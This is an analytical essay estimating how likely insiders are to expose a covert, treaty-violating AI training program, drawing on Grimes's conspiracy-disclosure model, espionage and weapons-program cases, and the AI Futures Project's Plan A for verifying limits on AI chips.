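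Comparing resignation dates with vesting dates could in principle show how much fear matters. If unvested equity holds worried staff back, resignations over safety should cluster just after shares vest. Axios notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had presumably waited until their shares vested. That is a guess about a few people, and no one has published the dates. If they did wait, their fear was strong enough to make them leave but not to make them give up a few months' shares. An engineer in a covert program who spoke out would be risking prison.

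Staff who have left may still be useful to inspectors. Researchers in a small field know who works on what, and they notice when a former colleague stops publishing, avoids talking about work, or takes a job she can't describe. An inspectorate could ask them about these changes without asking anyone to reveal a secret.

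## Estimating the chance that staff reveal a secret AI program

Most AI staff who fear their own work have resigned or spoken in general terms, and few have given away a secret. But an inspectorate might need only one insider in a thousand to talk, so the size of a program matters as well as the courage of each employee. A simple formula combines the two:

*chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − exp(−N × p × t)*

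N is the number of people who know the secret, t is the number of years they have to keep it, and p, the person-year rate, is the chance that one insider discloses it in a given year. Their product is the expected number of disclosures. If 1,000 people keep a secret for three years and one insider in 10,000 talks each year, the expected number is 0.3. The chance that nobody talks is exp(−0.3), meaning e (about 2.718) raised to the power −0.3, which is 0.74. The chance that somebody talks is therefore 26 percent.

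The insiders don't have to be alike, because p can be an average across them. But the formula assumes that each person decides independently and that every year is equally risky. The hardest part is choosing p, because nobody has observed the staff of a covert AI program.

### Three American scandals

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates how long the plots alleged by popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret if they were real. Grimes estimated p from three scandals that American insiders exposed. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, the NSA's surveillance of internet users. In 1972 Peter Buxtun drew attention to the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst exposed unscientific testing at the FBI's forensic laboratory.

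For each scandal, Grimes estimated how many people might have known and how long the secret lasted. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and calculated the lowest p that fits. PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gives 4.09 in a million. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gives 4.20 in a million. The FBI laboratory, with 500 people over six years, gives 245 in a million, about 60 times the PRISM figure. Grimes used the lowest figure in his calculations to give the conspirators every advantage.

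The low figures come from headcounts that Grimes considers too large. The 30,000 is the NSA's whole staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. The 6,700 is a recent count of officers across the entire Public Health Service, although its small venereal disease division ran the experiment. If only 1,000 people knew about PRISM, the same method gives about 120 in a million.

There is also an upward bias, because all three secrets came out. Grimes accepts that this might make his rate too high, but thinks the true rate is probably higher still, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. Watergate doesn't support this, because it is another secret that came out.

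Even an exact headcount would leave a lot of uncertainty, because each scandal provides only one exposure from which to estimate the rate. If the formula is right, a 90 percent interval for that rate runs from about a twentieth of the central estimate to three times it.

Grimes's rate also counts only disclosures that had an effect. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored them. Other people had raised ethical questions about Tuskegee before Buxtun's disclosure forced officials to act. Insiders therefore objected more often than the public found out.

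Five weeks after the paper appeared, *Correction* (Grimes 2016) fixed an error in Grimes's formula for groups whose size changes. Under the original formula, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as insiders died, which is impossible. The corrected formula adds up the risk year by year. Grimes's conclusions did not change, because they assumed a constant number of insiders, but the correction matters for an AI program that hires or dismisses people. For such a program, the total number of person-years replaces N × t.

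Grimes also mistakenly uses the chance that at least one insider talks in a year as the average number of disclosures in that year. A chance can't exceed one, so in his model a conspiracy of a billion people would still have a 37 percent chance of surviving its first year. The simple formula avoids this error. The two methods give nearly the same answer when disclosures are rare, but his understates the risk when they are common.

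### Spies and weapons programs

The PERSEREC database gives a second estimate. It lists 67 Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015, or about 2.6 a year. Assuming an average of 2.5 million Americans held security clearances over those years, the rate is about 1 in a million per year. Using only the 1.2 million top secret clearances that Wilder gives for 2015 roughly doubles the rate.

This estimate leaves out spies whom nobody caught, most anonymous leakers, and whistleblowers who used legal channels. It also wrongly includes the 43 percent of the 67 who had no clearance when they began. Removing them lowers the rate to about 0.6 in a million. More importantly, most people with clearances have never worked on anything that an agreement forbids. They have little moral reason to reveal their secrets, so their rate may be a poor predictor for engineers who know that their program is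 illegal.

The secret weapons programs are more like a covert AI program, but their headcounts are rough. The Soviet biological weapons program had between 1,000 and 16,000 knowledgeable staff and lasted 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, which gives a chance of between 4 and 63 in a million per person per year. If between 150 and 400 people knew enough at Dimona over 20 years, the chance there was between 125 and 333 in a million.

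The disclosure rate for the Manhattan Project depends heavily on who is counted. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts the project's peak staff at nearly 129,000. If that many people worked on it for three years and only Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass gave secrets away, the rate is about 8 per million people per year. If we count only the few hundred people whom the congressional committee thought able to help a foreign power, say 500, and only Fuchs and Hall as disclosers, the rate is about 1,300 per million per year.

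| Group | People who may have known | Years | Disclosures | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with clearances | 2.5 million (assumed) | 26 | 67 | 1 |
| NSA's PRISM program | 30,000 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Tuskegee experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1,000–16,000 | 16 | 1 | 4–63 |
| Israeli nuclear weapons | 150–400 | 20 | 1 | 125–333 |
| FBI forensic laboratory | 500 | 6 | 1 | 245 |
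| Manhattan Project scientists | 500 (assumed) | 3 | 2 | 1,300 |

The rates for PRISM, Tuskegee and the FBI laboratory use Grimes's method. The others are disclosures divided by person-years.

The weapons estimates leave out programs that no insider exposed, such as South Africa's. If there was one such program of similar size for every exposed one, the true rate would be about half the figure in the table. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about headcount, unless unexposed programs greatly outnumber exposed ones.

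A more serious problem is that the table doesn't show the pattern the formula predicts. With the same p, a secret that thousands of people share should come out much sooner than one that a few hundred share. Yet the Soviet program stayed secret for 16 years and the Israeli one for about 20. Soviet staff faced a harsher state and had more trouble travelling, which would lower their rate of disclosure, and two cases can differ by luck. But the high rates in the table mostly belong to small groups, possibly because N matters less than the formula implies. Large programs may employ more people who would never talk.

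### A program that lasts three years

The next table gives the chance that at least one insider discloses the secret within three years, at three different rates of disclosure. The lowest rate comes from the espionage cases and the middle one from Grimes. The highest is an illustrative rate, fifty times Grimes's figure and close to the rates for the FBI laboratory and Dimona.

| People who know | 1 in a million | 4 in a million | 200 in a million |
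|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 45% |
| 5,000 | 1.5% | 5.8% | 95% |

With 1,000 insiders, the average wait for a disclosure is 250 years at Grimes's rate and five years at the illustrative rate. The same program could therefore be almost certain to stay secret or quite likely to be exposed, depending on how much stronger the motive to talk is in a covert AI program than in ordinary secret work. Staff should disclose more often than in a typical cleared job if the program is illegal and they consider it dangerous, but less often if the state picks loyal staff and threatens them with prison. None of the estimates of p measures either effect.

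Someone unsure which rate is right should average the chances of exposure at each rate, not the rates. For a program with 5,000 insiders, weighting the two higher rates equally gives a 50 percent chance of exposure. Averaging the rates first would give 78 percent, which is too high because the chance of exposure can't exceed 100 percent, however high the rate.

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. He had in mind secrets that must last for decades, and at the rate of leaks per person he estimates, a program could involve about 4,200 people for three years with less than a 5 percent chance of exposure. A smaller program is even less likely to be exposed. With 100 insiders, an even chance of a disclosure within three years would require each insider to have about a 1 in 430 chance of talking each year. For comparison, fewer than one in 200 of OpenAI's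 staff signed *A Right to Warn*, which revealed no secrets.

A single training run may end before anyone is likely to disclose it. A twelve-day run is long enough for 1,000 chips to break the draft treaty's limit, but under the formula, even with 1,000 insiders and the illustrative rate, the chance of a disclosure in that time is under 1 percent. The months of preparation would raise that chance, but insiders will probably reveal continuing programs more often than individual runs.

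### How a program could change the numbers

Compartmentation lowers N. If only 300 people in a staff of 5,000 understand the purpose of the work, the chance of disclosure over three years falls from 95 percent to 16 percent at the illustrative rate. But the other 4,700 can also help inspectors, because an employee's account of her daily work may contradict the official declaration. If each of them is a tenth as likely as an informed insider to supply something useful, the chance rises to 37 percent.

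Vetting lowers p. According to AI Frontiers, the FBI rigorously checked everyone on the Manhattan Project, but the Army took Britain's word about Fuchs. If screening removed the people who account for half the risk, the chance of exposure for a program of 1,000 people would fall from 45 to 26 percent. Recruiting adds risk, because anyone who hears enough about the job to refuse it learns something about the program. Scher suggests that governments run sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project. A researcher who received a real offer could not be sure it wasn't a trap, so the safe choice would be to report it. Stings could deter a company or a private group, but a state that ran its own program would have no reason to run stings against it.

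Staff also influence each other. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes calls the process memoryless, meaning that a quiet year makes the next one neither safer nor more dangerous. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but people who work together are likely to make up their minds together. If 1,000 insiders formed 100 close teams, and each team was only as likely to produce a disclosure as one independent person, the risk would be 5.8 percent, the same as for 100 independent insiders.

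Alarm can spread in the same way. If an accident in the third year made everyone ten times as likely to talk that year, the chance that at least one of 1,000 insiders talks would rise from 45 to about 91 percent. Punishment could have a similar effect. Grimes expects that if a conspiracy quickly got rid of its own members, the panic and mistrust would make the remaining members more likely to talk.

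The risk probably also depends on how long people have worked in the program. Pasechnik took at least four years to go from doubt to defection. If a typical engineer needed two years, a three-year program would be at real risk only in its last year, and the chance of a disclosure among 1,000 insiders would fall from 45 to 18 percent. The well-known whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample acted faster, mostly within a year, but few of them faced a hostile state.

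A disclosure helps inspectors only if it reaches them and they believe it. If they accept one true report in four, the 45 percent chance of at least one disclosure becomes a 14 percent chance of at least one that they accept. Tawfiq's answers about Iraq were accurate, but the CIA dismissed them. A second insider would make a report more credible, as one did for the Soviet bomb project, but with 1,000 insiders and the illustrative rate, the chance of at least two disclosures within three years is 12 percent.

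AI may make this problem worse. Mulligan expects it to fill the information available to intelligence services with disinformation and noise, and to make electronic communications less secure. He concludes that human sources will become more important. But he also thinks counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources, which would make talking more dangerous for insiders.

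### Fewer people who need to know

If Scher is right that violators will eventually not need human experts, automation would reduce N more than any security rule could. Reducing a program's staff from 1,000 people to 100 lowers the illustrative chance of exposure over three years from 45 percent to 5.8 percent.

This works only for a program that is small from the start. Someone who leaves still knows the secret, so N should include former staff. If a program replaced 900 of its 1,000 researchers with AI systems after a year, all 1,000 could still talk in the second and third years. The 900 might also be more willing to talk, since they would no longer have jobs to protect. A careful program would keep paying them or wait to start until it needed very few people.

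The remaining staff would also be different. The few senior researchers and managers running a largely automated program would have the most responsibility for it, and under the draft treaty they might have the most to fear from exposure. Technicians who repair the machines would have less to lose but would also know less about the program. Both changes would reduce the chance of a convincing report, even if the average rate from earlier programs still applied.

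### The AI Futures Project's covert-project analysis

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads a team of forecasters at the nonprofit AI Futures Project. In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040*, a long scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *AI 2040* describes the plan, called Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without the agreement.

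In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, explains how it deals with cheating. The two countries take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones through manufacturers' customer records, and move them to data centers that both sides audit. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. It then assumes that China hides the other 1.5 percent and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The team calculates that this would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, so the plan aims to achieve its goals before then.

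This argument holds even if no insider ever talks, so it is sturdier than one that depends on whistleblowers. But it depends heavily on the share of chips that stays hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far can be traced, and that around a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. That is about 5 percent, more than three times the share in Plan A. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Plan A assumes an agreement with audits and access to records. But a covert project with three times as many chips would presumably need less time.

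*How to Catch a GPU* recommends adding whistleblower programs to other ways of finding hidden data centers. Nuclear inspectors' experience supports using several methods. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the international inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites. Even so, outsiders discovered every weapons program involved, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. If insiders have a 45 percent chance of exposing a covert AI program and other methods have an independent 40 percent chance, the combined chance is 67 percent.

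Plan A's slow timetable would also make a disclosure more likely. With 1,000 insiders, the illustrative rate gives an 86 percent chance of a disclosure over ten years, up from 45 percent over three. At Grimes's rate, the chance over ten years is still only about 4 percent. Limiting a covert project's chips therefore helps both by delaying the project and by giving its staff more time to change their minds.

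Plan A also requires AI research to be completely open to the public, which lowers the chance that staff reveal a secret program. A covert project could copy the published research, so it would need engineers to run large systems but fewer researchers of its own, and fewer people would know what it was doing.

In *Plan A*, a follow-up post about further research, the team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and that substantial uncertainty remains. It thinks more work could improve the analysis considerably and identify more ways to prevent or detect such projects. The team also mentions reliable lie detectors as a technology that would leave the world better prepared for superintelligence. With such devices, inspectors could question staff directly, and finding a covert program would depend much less on anyone's willingness to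 talk. The program's leaders would then have a strong reason to keep staff away from inspectors.

One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, argued that limits on large data centers are not enough because researchers may find a far more efficient way to train AI, and superhuman AI might then run on modest hardware. Another commenter thought this unlikely, saying that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, but gave no source for the figure. The first critic wanted legal limits on sharing AI research. The team replied that such limits would have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

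If the critic is right, a covert project could be small and quick. Even at the illustrative rate, a project with fifty staff that finished within a year would have about a 1 percent chance of being exposed by one of them.
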